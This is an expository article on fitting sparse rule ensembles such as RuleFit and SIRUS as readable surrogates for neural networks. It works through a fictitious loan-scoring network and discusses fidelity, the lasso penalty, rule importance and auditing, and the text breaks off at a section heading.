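# Sparse rule ensembles as surrogates for neural networks: fidelity and use in auditing

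## Surrogates, rules and audits: the background

A sparse rule ensemble is a prediction model made of a short, weighted list of if-then rules. Analysts usually fit one to data, but they can also fit it to another model's predictions. If that model is a neural network, the rules serve as a readable stand-in for it, called a surrogate. Surrogates are useful to lenders, hospitals and regulators, who are often accountable for networks whose workings nobody can follow. How much they can learn about a network from its surrogate is disputed, partly because people use a few terms loosely. Most of the evidence concerns tabular data, which has named columns and one row per case.

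### A network that scores loan applicants

Suppose a lender keeps a table of past applicants. Each row holds five inputs (annual income, debt as a share of income, missed payments in the past two years, years in the current job, and age) and one outcome, whether the applicant later defaulted. The lender trains a network on these rows and uses it to score new applicants. The lender and its figures are fictitious, but the experiments in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) used a similar network, with three layers, to predict default from six columns of a public home-credit data set. A real lender might well prefer an ensemble of decision trees. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), such ensembles have repeatedly outperformed neural networks on typical credit data in benchmark studies.

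A feedforward network, the standard type for tabular data, is a function from inputs to a number or a category, as El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, describe it. Between input and output lie layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of what the previous layer produced and passes it through a fixed curve. If the lender's network has one hidden layer of 16 units and uses the curve tanh, its score for an applicant $x$ is

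$$f(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{16} v_j \tanh(w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

Training adjusts the numbers $c$, $v_j$, $w_j$ and $b_j$ until the scores fit the recorded outcomes. These numbers, 113 in this case, are the network's weights.

The score is the log-odds of default, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of default. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, −1.39 to 20% and −2.20 to 10%. Log-odds are convenient for a model that adds up contributions because they have no limits, whereas probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the score multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7, whatever the applicant's starting score. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default exceeds 20%, which corresponds to a score above −1.39.

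A model can fit the rows it was trained on and still fail on new ones, so analysts fit it on some of the rows, the training set, and test it on the others, the test set. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, split the records of a large stroke trial by date. The 11,749 patients who entered up to March 1995 went into the training set and the 7,686 who entered later into the test set. A split by date is a harder test than a random one because the later patients may differ from the earlier ones, and it is also closer to the lender's situation.

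### Seeing the weights and sending queries

Anyone with the lender's file can look at all 113 weights, but no single weight is a reason for a refusal. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden unit leaves the score unchanged, as does reordering the 16 units. More than $10^{18}$ different sets of weights therefore compute exactly the same scores, so any reasons for a refusal belong to the function as a whole.

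In a study of simulated patients, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) applied this kind of reshuffling to two small networks and gave the weights to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model. Astra read the same relationships from the altered networks as from the originals, at almost the same strengths. Some networks' weights can now be read, then, but the ability becomes unreliable at a few thousand weights. Without tools, Astra recovered a planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found a planted interaction between two inputs in only one run of three.

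Language models also get rather shallow information from raw weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, trained networks on three games of their own and showed Astra the weights. It worked out where things were on the board, which a simple heatmap of the first layer also shows, but mostly missed what the actions did. In the whack-a-mole game, it identified the nine holes but misread the whack action. For a lender's network, the equivalent would be knowing that debt matters without knowing how the network uses it.

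The alternative is to query the network by sending it inputs and recording the outputs. Liu and Yang gave Astra a calculator in two versions, one that held the weights and one that returned only predictions. With either version, Astra recovered the planted relationship in every run, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and Liu and Yang found no measurable advantage from seeing the weights. These were small networks with simple planted structure, so the result is weak evidence about image or language models. For tabular networks, it suggests that an investigator who can run computations freely loses less than one might expect by not having the weights.

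In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) use "black-box" for access by queries alone, "white-box" for access to weights and other internals, and "outside-the-box" for access to materials such as documentation and training data. They argue that white-box and outside-the-box access allow far more scrutiny than black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least query access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. The two positions are compatible, because query access can be necessary without being sufficient.

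Some auditors cannot query the model they are auditing. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017), for example, used fixed files of cases that the model had already scored. An auditor can still fit a surrogate to such a file, because fitting requires only the model's outputs for a set of cases. But the file contains only people who actually applied, whereas an auditor with query access could also test the model on invented applicants.

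### Surrogates, distillation and rules

A surrogate is a simpler model $g$ that an analyst fits to the network's outputs and reads in the network's place. This fitting is called distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another instead of on observed outcomes. The lender would run 10,000 past applicants through the network and fit $g$ to the resulting scores, ignoring the record of who repaid. A worked example in *ReasonX* (2026) trains a network, collects its predicted labels and fits a decision tree three levels deep to them in five lines of code.

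In their survey of the field, Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the general problem as a trade between two costs. With the network as $f$, it reads

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g, f) + \lambda R(g).$$

$L$ measures how far the surrogate's outputs lie from the network's, $R$ penalizes complexity (the number of rules, say), and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. $\mathcal{G}$ is the family of models simple enough to read. Raising $\lambda$ gives a shorter surrogate that usually agrees less well with the network. Vidal and Ferry point out that most surrogates have to agree with the original only on a finite set of cases, so the two functions can differ elsewhere.

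Here, a rule is a conjunction of simple conditions on the inputs. It equals 1 when all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Its support is the share of a data set for which it holds, so a rule that applies to 600 of the 10,000 applicants has a support of 6%. A rule ensemble is a weighted sum of many rules, often with some linear terms. It is sparse when most of the candidate terms have weight zero. The RuleFit algorithm, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu published in 2008, takes its candidate rules from decision trees and penalizes the size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero.

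For the lender's network, the result might be

$$g(x) = -2.5 + 1.4\,r_1(x) + 0.9\,r_2(x) - 0.7\,r_3(x),$$

with these rules:

| Rule | Holds when | Effect on the log-odds of default |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | two or more missed payments, and debt above 40% of income | +1.4 |
| $r_2$ | income below 30,000, and less than two years in the current job | +0.9 |
| $r_3$ | debt at or below 20% of income | −0.7 |

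One applicant has three missed payments, debt at 45% of income, an income of 42,000 and six years in the job. Only $r_1$ holds, so the surrogate's score is −1.1, a 25% chance of default. If the network's score is −1.3, or 21%, both models lead to a refusal despite the slight difference in scores. Another applicant has no missed payments, debt at 30% of income, an income of 26,000 and one year in the job. Only $r_2$ holds, and the surrogate's score of −1.6, or 17%, leads to a loan, while the network's score of −1.2, or 23%, leads to a refusal.

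Fidelity is the agreement between the surrogate and the network over a stated set of inputs. Some measures of fidelity compare scores, while others compare only decisions. Accuracy is the agreement between a model's outputs and what actually happened. If the second applicant takes a loan elsewhere and repays it, the surrogate's output for that applicant was accurate even though it disagreed with the network's.

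### Three claims that sound alike

If the lender publishes the three rules under the heading "How our network scores applicants", a reader could take this to mean that the rules give the same answers as the network, or that they use the same inputs for the same reasons. Many readers will also conclude that people with missed payments and heavy debts default more often. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

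It is easiest to check whether the surrogate's answers match the network's. This requires both models' scores for the same set of applicants, but no repayment records.

A surrogate can give the same answers as a network for different reasons, usually because some inputs are correlated. For example, older applicants tend to have been in their jobs for longer. Suppose the network uses years in the job and ignores age. A surrogate with a rule about applicants under 27, instead of one about job tenure, could still track the network closely as long as age and tenure remain correlated. The lender would then seem to score people by age when it does not. If the network instead used age and the surrogate used tenure, the rules would hide the lender's use of age.

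Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, demonstrated the problem on a different kind of explanation, the Shapley value, which divides a prediction among the inputs. They trained a linear model of mortality without body mass index. One version of the Shapley value still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it correlates with inputs that the model did use. With a model of loan defaults, they then reset applicants' inputs to average values one by one, starting with those an explanation ranked highest. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when the ranking came from the version that credits only inputs the model uses. An applicant who follows the other ranking may work to change an input that has no effect on the score.

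Terms for this distinction vary across the literature. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, call agreement between predictions external fidelity and agreement between decision processes internal fidelity. One way to estimate internal fidelity is to rank the inputs by importance in each model and compare the rankings. This is a fairly weak test, since two models can rank the inputs alike but combine them differently. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, which requires each step of the explanation to match the network's internal mechanism. Below, internal fidelity means that the surrogate relies on the same inputs and interactions as the network, which is stricter than matching importance rankings but does not require the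 same mechanism.

A surrogate can match a model closely and still be wrong about the world. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate for a network that predicts medical insurance costs scored 0.92 on the paper's measure of how closely it matched the network, but it predicted the actual costs poorly. On the stroke data, Liu and Yang had Astra audit eight models by querying them, and it found 601 relationships that were not on a list of established risk factors. Only 68 of these (11%) held in patients who entered the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs with random directions. Liu and Yang think most of the relationships that failed still described the models accurately, since a flexible model picks up noise and a faithful description includes that noise.

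Auditors often want a surrogate to reproduce the network's mistakes. If the network wrongly treats missed payments as a good sign, a surrogate with high fidelity has to contain the same mistake, and one that corrects it is useless for finding the fault. Tan and colleagues apply this idea by fitting one transparent model to the scores and another of the same type to the actual outcomes, such as loan defaults, and looking for places where the two differ. Only the model fitted to the scores is a surrogate, which they call a "mimic model". The other shows what the records support. A difference between the models is a lead to follow up, since it may also come from too little data or from inputs missing in the file.

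### Explaining one refusal, or the whole network

The rules $r_1$ to $r_3$ form a global surrogate, a single model meant to stand in for the network on all applicants. A refused applicant usually wants a local explanation, which covers only one decision. It might, for example, assign each input a share of the decision, so that an age of 55 accounts for 40% of a rejection, or state a change that would have reversed the outcome, such as being 50 or younger. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) gives both examples.

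Some local explanations are also surrogates. The popular method LIME generates variations on an applicant's data, collects the network's outputs for them and fits a small linear model only to these results. The model can be accurate for that applicant but badly wrong for another. A global surrogate spreads its errors over all applicants, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that it may smooth away regions where the network behaves differently.

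A global surrogate that matches a network well on average may not explain individual decisions, even though the rules that hold for an applicant look like the reasons for the decision. The network refused the applicant with an income of 26,000, but the surrogate would have approved the application, so its rules cannot explain the refusal.

### What an audit asks

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards fixed in advance. An organisation's own staff carry out internal audits, while external audits are done by outsiders, whom the public finds more credible. The loan case needs a narrower definition, in which an audit examines a model to answer stated questions about its behaviour. Does the network refuse applicants over 60 more often than younger ones with the same finances?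 Does a higher income ever raise the predicted risk? Does the network consistently get the risk wrong for any group?

Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from explainability because outsiders can check a system against a standard even if nobody can explain how it works, provided they have records, data and access. The lender's auditor could investigate each of the questions above by querying the network directly, using repayment records for the last one. Rules would need to add something to these queries, perhaps by pointing to a group that nobody had thought to ask about, or by giving a court or a customer something to read.

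Whether they can do so depends on how closely, and on which inputs, a rule list short enough to read can copy a network. It also depends on what an auditor may conclude about the network from the copy. The same three lines could correctly predict the network's answers, misrepresent how it reaches them, and give no information about who repays.

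## How RuleFit builds a rule ensemble and how it is fitted to a network

The three rules in the lender's example are fictitious. A real list comes from an algorithm, whose settings influence which groups of applicants appear in the rules. The standard choice is RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu designed in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles* (2008) to predict recorded outcomes, such as who defaulted. To copy a network, an analyst only has to replace the recorded outcomes with the network's outputs as the labels, but this also changes what several of the settings do.

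RuleFit first grows a few hundred small decision trees. It then turns every branch of every tree into a candidate rule and fits a weight for each rule.

### Growing the trees

A decision tree splits the rows of a table by one condition after another until each row lands in a final group, called a leaf. All rows in a leaf get the same prediction. RuleFit grows its trees by boosting, in which each new tree corrects errors that remain after the earlier ones. The process starts from the best constant prediction, $F_0$, which under squared error is the average outcome. At step $m$, the algorithm draws a random subsample $S_m$ of the training rows, looks for the tree $T_m$ that most reduces the remaining error on those rows, and adds a fraction $\nu$ of it to the running prediction:

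$$T_m = \arg\min_{T} \sum_{i \in S_m} L\big(y_i,\; F_{m-1}(x_i) + T(x_i)\big), \qquad F_m = F_{m-1} + \nu\, T_m.$$

$L$ is the loss, for example the squared difference between outcome and prediction. Friedman and Popescu set $\nu$ to 0.01, so a single tree barely changes the running prediction and the next tree is fitted to nearly the same errors. The trees still differ because each is fitted to a different subsample of the rows. A subsample contains the smaller of $N/2$ and $100 + 6\sqrt{N}$ rows, which is 700 of the lender's 10,000 applicants.

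The size of each tree is random too. Its number of leaves is

$$t_m = 2 + \lfloor \gamma_m \rfloor,$$

where $\gamma_m$ comes from an exponential distribution with mean $\bar{L} - 2$ and the brackets mean rounding down. With the default of $\bar{L} = 4$, about 39% of the trees have only two leaves, while 5% have eight or more. The mixture matters because a rule needs at least two conditions to express an interaction between two inputs, such as debt that counts for more after missed payments. Two-leaf trees yield only rules with a single condition. Large trees yield mostly rules with many conditions, which are a clumsy way to describe the effect of one input.

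### Turning nodes into rules

Suppose one tree splits the lender's applicants at two missed payments, and then splits those with two or more at a debt of 40% of income. It has three leaves. Apart from the root, which contains everybody, it has four nodes, and each of them is a rule:

- two or more missed payments
- fewer than two missed payments
- two or more missed payments, and debt above 40% of income
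- two or more missed payments, and debt at or below 40% of income

The rule with high debt is $r_1$ from the lender's list. RuleFit keeps the conditions and throws away the tree's own predictions. A tree with $t$ leaves has $2t - 1$ nodes including the root, so the number of candidate rules from $M$ trees is

$$K = \sum_{m=1}^{M} 2(t_m - 1).$$

In their worked examples, Friedman and Popescu grow 333 trees and get about 2,000 candidates.

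Many candidate rules are redundant. The rules for "two or more" and "fewer than two" missed payments always add up to 1, and the rule for two or more is the sum of the two rules below it in the tree. Without a penalty, infinitely many sets of weights would give the same predictions. A rule's weight in the finished list depends on which related rules are also included.

### Adding straight lines

Rules are bad at straight lines. If risk rises steadily with debt, a rule ensemble has to imitate the slope with a staircase of small steps. RuleFit therefore also offers each numeric input as a candidate term, after cutting off its extreme values:

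$$l_j(x_j) = \min\big(\delta_j^{+},\; \max(\delta_j^{-},\, x_j)\big).$$

The limits are typically the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the data. If 97.5% of applicants earn less than 140,000, an income of two million is treated as 140,000, which keeps a few extreme values from distorting the fitted line.

Friedman and Popescu tested adding linear terms to the rules, using simulated data designed to favour such terms. Of the 100 inputs, five had a strongly curved joint effect, 30 had linear effects and 65 had none. A purely linear model did poorly, rules alone did somewhat better, and the combination was the most accurate. On a set of 100 more irregular functions, adding linear terms made practically no difference. Adding them seldom does harm, because the penalty removes terms that do not help.

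### Fitting the weights

The model is a sum of all the candidates,

$$F(x) = a_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k r_k(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} b_j l_j(x_j),$$

and RuleFit chooses the weights by minimizing

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, F(x_i)\big) + \lambda \left( \sum_{k=1}^{K} |a_k| + \sum_{j=1}^{n} |b_j| \right).$$

The second part is the lasso penalty, which grows with the absolute size of every weight. A term gets a weight of exactly zero if including it would reduce the loss by less than it would increase the penalty. Before fitting, RuleFit rescales each linear term to a standard deviation of 0.4. This is the average standard deviation of a rule if all supports between 0 and 1 are equally common, so the penalty treats linear terms and rules roughly equally. The analyst usually sets $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model with several values of $\lambda$ on part of the data, measuring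 the error on the rest, and keeping the value with the lowest error.

The penalty is harder on rules that hold for very few cases or for nearly all of them. A rule with support $s$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, which is 0.5 at a support of 50% but only 0.1 at 1%. Analysts often divide every predictor by its standard deviation before a lasso fit so that the penalty treats all of them alike. Friedman and Popescu deliberately leave the rules as they are. The effect is easiest to see for a single rule under squared error. If $\tilde{a}$ is the weight that fits best without a penalty, the lasso weight is

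$$a = \operatorname{sign}(\tilde{a}) \cdot \max\left( |\tilde{a}| - \frac{\lambda}{2N\,s(1-s)},\; 0 \right).$$

With the lender's 10,000 applicants and $\lambda = 200$, a rule with $\tilde{a} = 0.8$ keeps a weight of 0.76 if it holds for half of the applicants and 0.69 if it holds for 10%. If it holds for only 1%, the reduction is 1.01, which is more than 0.8, so the rule disappears. A rule that holds for 99% disappears as well, because its negation holds for 1% and the reduction is the same. The reduction at 1% support is about 25 times that at 50%. With standardized rules, it would be only five times as large.

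Rare rules receive a larger penalty to make the fitted model less variable. Few training rows determine a rare rule's weight, so a handful of unusual outcomes could easily make that weight large.

### Which terms matter

Weights alone do not rank the rules, since a large weight on a rule that almost never holds changes few predictions. Friedman and Popescu define a global importance for the whole data set and a local one for a single case $x$:

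$$I_k = |a_k| \sqrt{s_k(1-s_k)}, \qquad I_k(x) = |a_k| \cdot |r_k(x) - s_k|.$$

The local importance of a rule is how much the prediction for $x$ would change if one deleted the rule and adjusted the constant to keep the average prediction the same. The global importance is the root mean square of the local values over the data. Likewise, the global importance of a linear term is $|b_j|$ times the standard deviation of $l_j$, and its local importance is $|b_j|$ times the distance of $l_j(x)$ from the mean of $l_j$.

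Suppose the lender's list contained a rule with a weight of 0.8 that holds for 10% of applicants. Its global importance is $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.24$. Its local importance is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ for an applicant who satisfies it and 0.08 for everyone else. A rule with a weight of 0.5 that holds for half of the applicants has a global importance of 0.25, so it ranks just above the first rule. Yet the first rule multiplies the odds of default by 2.2 for one applicant in ten. Anyone who reads only the top of a global ranking can miss the rules that matter most to a small group.

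An input's importance comes from the terms that contain it. Each rule's importance is divided equally among the inputs in its conditions, so half of $r_1$'s importance goes to missed payments and half to debt. The analyst can also average the local values over a subset, such as the refused applicants. Friedman and Popescu did this with data on house prices in Boston neighbourhoods and found that the share of "lower status" residents dominated the lowest tenth of predictions, while the number of rooms mattered most in the highest tenth.

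### How sparse is sparse?

Friedman and Popescu's first example uses simulated data, so the model can be compared with the truth. They generated 5,000 rows with 100 inputs, of which only eight affected the outcome. Three of these interacted with one another, two others interacted as a pair, one had a curved effect of its own, and two had linear effects. They added noise to the outcomes, with a standard deviation half that of the true function.

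RuleFit returned a model with 351 nonzero terms. Its error against the true function was 0.18, on a scale where 1 is the error of always guessing the median. A version limited to single-condition rules, which cannot express interactions, had an error of 0.43, and a linear model had an error of 0.58. The six most important terms involved relevant inputs, and one of them required high values of all three inputs that acted jointly. None of the 92 irrelevant inputs had more than 5% of the importance of the relevant ones.

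The Boston data have 506 neighbourhoods and 13 inputs, and RuleFit kept 215 terms. Its average cross-validation error was 0.33 on a similar scale, compared with 0.37 without interactions and 0.49 for a linear model. Interactions helped much less than in the simulation, which Friedman and Popescu had designed to contain strong ones.

Both models are sparse because most candidates have a weight of zero. According to Friedman and Popescu, the penalty usually removes 80% to 90% of candidates, which would still leave 200 to 400 out of 2,000. The Boston model has 215 terms, one for every 2.4 neighbourhoods, and a reader would have to check all of them to work out a single prediction by hand. In *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction*, Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2020) limit their method to 25 rules. They admit that this number is arbitrary, and the method rarely needs that many.

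Because the list is long, Friedman and Popescu read only the most important terms. They call the top six of the 351 a "reasonable qualitative description" of the true function, which seems fair. But the error of 0.18 is for the model with all 351 terms, and they give no error for the six alone. A lender that publishes only the top six rules of a long list therefore cannot quote the whole list's accuracy for them.

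The Boston model also shows that a cut-off on importance can hide rules that apply to few cases. Its third most important term is a rule that adds about $10,100 to the predicted house price in five of the 506 neighbourhoods, all in Back Bay and Beacon Hill. It ranks that high only because its weight is so large. With a weight of $2,000, its importance would be 7 on a scale where the top term has 100, while the least important of the nine terms that Friedman and Popescu print has 18. A rule with a similar weight that covers 23% of the neighbourhoods has an importance of 35.

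### Replacing the outcomes with the network's outputs

To turn RuleFit into a method for surrogates, the analyst replaces each outcome $y_i$ with the network's output $f(x_i)$. The fitted model is then the surrogate $g$, with weights that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_i), g(x_i)\big) + \lambda \left( \sum_{k} |a_k| + \sum_{j} |b_j| \right).$$

The trees must also be grown on $f(x_i)$, because trees grown on repayment records would split where the default rate changes, which may not be where the network's scores change. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) fitted RuleFit and two related methods to the predictions of a random forest, a large set of trees whose predictions are averaged. They call this "oracle coaching". The methods used only the forest's predictions, so the procedure is the same for a network.

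When RuleFit is fitted to a network's scores instead of real outcomes, the labels contain no noise. Two applicants with identical inputs may differ in whether they repay, but the network gives them the same score. In Friedman and Popescu's simulation, the model's error was 0.49 against the noisy outcomes but 0.18 against the true function. With real outcomes, nobody can calculate the error against the true function, because that function is unknown. For a surrogate, the network is the true function, so an analyst can measure the error on any input with one query.

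The remaining error then occurs because the rules cannot fully express what the network does. Sometimes this error can be removed entirely. The survey by Vidal and Ferry covers an algorithm, published by Vidal and Schiffer in 2020, that converts any random forest or boosted tree ensemble into a single tree with exactly the same predictions. But the lender's network has smooth curves, which no finite set of steps and straight lines can match everywhere. The surrogate will therefore be wrong about the same applicants in the same direction each time, and collecting more data will not average these errors out.

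Labels are also easier to get when the ensemble is fitted to a network. A lender has repayment records only for people who got a loan, and each record takes years to arrive, but querying the network labels any input in a fraction of a second. With 100,000 labelled inputs and 2,000 candidate terms, the weights are unlikely to reflect accidents of the sample.

When RuleFit predicts outcomes, cross-validation chooses $\lambda$ to stop the model from adding terms that fit noise. A network's labels are noise-free, and with plenty of them, further terms mostly keep improving the fit, so cross-validation tends to favour a very small $\lambda$ and a very long list. To get a list of readable length, the analyst has to set a larger $\lambda$ and accept a larger error than the longer list would give. Since the loss is a sum over all the inputs, $\lambda$ must also grow with their number. In the single-rule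 calculation, raising $N$ from 10,000 to 100,000 with $\lambda$ still at 200 makes the penalty's reduction of each weight ten times smaller, and the rule with 1% support returns with a weight of 0.70.

Some of RuleFit's safeguards lose their purpose when it is fitted to a network's outputs. Its extra penalty on rare rules protects against noisy outcomes in small groups, but an analyst who can query the network can send it more inputs from those groups. An audit may well be about small groups, so it seems better to standardize the rules or include more such cases. Losses that play down large errors also lose their purpose. Friedman and Popescu used one on the Boston data to guard against outliers, but an extreme output from a network is not a recording error, and an auditor may want to know about it.

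The lasso also shrinks the weights of the terms it keeps, so the surrogate understates their effects. Once the list is short, the analyst can refit the remaining weights without a penalty. This is risky with noisy outcomes and many terms, but much less risky with 15 terms and 100,000 exact labels.

### Choosing the target, the queries and the length

The lender's network produces a log-odds score, from which the lender calculates a probability and then a decision. A surrogate can copy any of these. The worked example in *ReasonX* uses the predicted class, which is the natural target if only decisions matter or if the auditor sees nothing else. But an applicant with a 21% risk and one with a 90% risk then get the same label, "refuse", so the surrogate can't learn the difference. Also, if logistic regression is used to fit the weights to predicted classes, and some combination of rules perfectly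 separates refusals from approvals, larger weights always fit better. Only the penalty then limits the weights, so their size depends on $\lambda$ rather than on the network's confidence.

Probabilities keep more information, but a sum of rules can fall below 0 or above 1. Log-odds have no such limits, but squared error on this scale gives a lot of weight to differences that don't matter in practice. The gap between risks of 0.1% and 0.01% is 2.3 in log-odds, while the gap between 15% and 25% is 0.64. Confusing the first two risks therefore adds 13 times as much squared error as confusing the second two, even though only the second mistake can change a decision at the lender's 20% threshold. One remedy is to add up the rules in log-odds but measure the error in probabilities.

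The analyst also has to choose the inputs. Past applicants are the obvious choice, and if there are too few, the analyst can generate more inputs. TREPAN, an early method for extracting a decision tree from a network, also generated its own inputs. If the generated inputs all lie close to one applicant, the result is a local surrogate, and *ReasonX* treats its explanations as valid only for that applicant.

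A rule's support, and therefore its importance, depends on the chosen inputs. Suppose the rule with a weight of 0.8 holds for 10% of past applicants but for half of the invented ones. Its global importance rises from 0.24 to 0.40, although neither the network nor the weight has changed. Past applicants' inputs are also correlated, which can lead RuleFit to include interactions that the copied function does not have.

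No single length is correct for the list, but an analyst can show how the error changes with length. *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (2026) does this for models of outcomes, reporting the average error over 15 repetitions for each number of rules, up to a fixed limit on complexity. For a surrogate, the analyst can lower $\lambda$ step by step before publishing a list and record the disagreement with the network at 5, 10, 20 and 50 terms. If 20 terms are hardly better than 10, the shorter list is the sensible choice. If the disagreement is still falling steeply at 50, no short list will describe this network well. The number of conditions also matters, since ten rules with five conditions each are harder to read than 20 rules with one each.

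### Other ways to select the rules

Several later methods keep the idea of taking rules from trees but replace the lasso. One complaint is that the lasso cannot remove hundreds of useless rules without also shrinking the good ones. Nalenz and Villani (2017), in *Tree ensembles with rule structured horseshoe regularization*, use a horseshoe prior instead. This is a Bayesian device that pulls small weights strongly towards zero and leaves large ones almost untouched. Their version also favours simple and common rules. For a rule with support $s$ and $l$ conditions, the default scale of the prior is

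$$A = \frac{2\min(s,\, 1-s)}{l^{2}}.$$

A rule with one condition and a support of 50% gets a scale of 1. A rule with two conditions and a support of 10% gets a scale of 0.05, so it needs much stronger evidence to keep a large weight. On 16 data sets, the method's error averaged 4% above that of the best method for each data set, compared with 18% for RuleFit.

The resulting lists are not necessarily easier to read. On the Boston data, the two most important rules had weights of +24.1 and −21.9. Both apply to areas with few "lower status" residents and without the very largest houses, but the second excludes areas next to the employment centres. In almost all the areas the first rule covers, the second also applies and their combined effect is only +2.2. Just six areas get the full +24.1. Someone who read the top rule alone would think it had a huge effect across much of the city. The prior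 also does not set weights to exactly zero, so Nalenz and Villani needed a separate pruning step, which left 106 terms.

SR4-Fit, by Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026), in *SR4-Fit*, splits the work between two sets of weights. The weights $\beta$ make the predictions, while $w$ decides which terms stay, and the method minimizes

$$\sum_{i} L\big(y_i, F_\beta(x_i)\big) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j| + \frac{\kappa}{2} \sum_j (\beta_j - w_j)^2.$$

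The fitting alternates between updating $\beta$ and $w$. For a given $\beta$, the best $w_j$ is $\beta_j$ moved towards zero by $\lambda/\kappa$, or zero if $|\beta_j|$ is smaller than that. With $\lambda/\kappa = 0.1$, a weight of 0.8 stays in the model and one of 0.08 drops out. Substituting this $w$ back into the formula keeps the lasso's penalty for large weights but penalizes the square of small ones, which tends to spread weight over overlapping rules instead of picking one.

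SR4-Fit improves modestly on RuleFit. It explained an average of 64% of the variance across eight regression data sets, compared with 60% for RuleFit, and the two performed almost equally well on six classification data sets. Murali Krishnan and Hougen also combine accuracy, stability, number of rules and rule length in a single score. SR4-Fit scored best on two of the eight regression data sets, and a plain decision tree scored best on four.

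Node harvest, introduced by Meinshausen (2010), gives the weights a more direct meaning. Each rule carries the average label of the training cases that satisfy it, and a prediction is the weighted average of these values over the rules that apply. The weights cannot be negative, and for each training case the weights of the rules that apply must add up to 1. These constraints alone make most weights zero, so there is no $\lambda$ to choose.

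One of Meinshausen's examples is close to a surrogate. He fitted node harvest to 250 runs of a climate model, each with different values for 29 parameters, to predict the warming that the model produced over 50 years. Node harvest kept 14 of 1,000 candidate rules. Five of the 14 rules applied to one new run, with averages between 1.94 and 2.30 degrees, and the weighted prediction was 2.01 degrees. With the lender's network, each rule would give the average score of a group of applicants, which is easy to explain to a customer.

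Meinshausen proves that node harvest's fitted values, which are averages, always vary less than the labels, so a node harvest surrogate will underestimate the network's highest scores and overestimate its lowest. This shrinkage is useful when outcomes are noisy, but a network's outputs have no noise, so here it only adds error. In Meinshausen's experience, rule ensembles like RuleFit are often more accurate when there is little noise, and node harvest is better when there is a lot. That favours RuleFit for copying networks, although he was comparing the methods on outcomes, not on a network's outputs.

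The lasso is also unstable when several rules overlap heavily, because a small change in the data can make it drop one and keep another. SIRUS, the method of Bénard and colleagues, addresses this by growing a random forest in which splits can occur only at the deciles of each input, so that the same rule appears in many trees. It keeps the rules that appear in more than a certain share of the trees and removes those that are combinations of more frequent ones. It then fits weights to the remaining rules, with a penalty on the squared weights. It sets the threshold by balancing accuracy against stability, the average share of rules common to two lists built from different parts of the data. The classification version, *SIRUS* (2019), works in the same way but estimates the probability of a class.

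On one housing data set, Bénard and colleagues obtained these results:

| Method | Number of rules | Stability | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit (rules only) | 54 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Node harvest | 40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| SIRUS | 6 | 0.82 | 0.30 |

SIRUS's six rules are readable and stable, but they leave almost twice as much variance unexplained as RuleFit's 54. When Bénard and colleagues let SIRUS use about 50 rules, the unexplained proportion fell to 0.20. The trade-off is sharpest on this data set. On diabetes patient data, 12 SIRUS rules did as well as 25 from RuleFit.

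Surrogates can be unstable even though their labels contain no noise. RuleFit draws its subsamples and tree sizes at random, and Bénard and colleagues point out that running it twice on the same data produces different rule lists. Two auditors could therefore query the same network about the same applicants and still publish different rules. Bénard and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, two lists that their own method, SIRUS, produces from independent samples become identical as the samples grow. An analyst with unlimited queries can collect larger samples than one who has to wait for outcomes, and so can get closer to identical lists.

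## Extracting rules from neural networks: from the weights or from the outputs

RuleFit uses only a network's outputs, so the lender could run it without looking at the 113 weights. An analyst who derives a rule from the weights instead can sometimes guarantee that it holds for every possible applicant, whereas a rule fitted to outputs may fail on inputs the analyst never tried. The guarantee usually requires a much longer list of rules, and methods that provide it often work only on small networks.

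In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) divided the methods into three kinds, and later reviews still use this division. Decompositional methods describe each hidden and output unit by rules, then combine these into rules that relate the inputs to the output. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and look only at which outputs go with which inputs. Eclectic methods mix the two. One, for example, prunes unimportant inputs and connections from the network and then fits a decision tree to what remains.

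Fitting RuleFit or any other surrogate to a network's outputs alone is a pedagogical method. El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that surrogate fitting is decompositional if the analyst fits a small model to each unit instead of one to the whole network. They reviewed 81 extraction methods, the earliest from 1988, and found that most suit only shallow networks.

### Reading rules from a single unit

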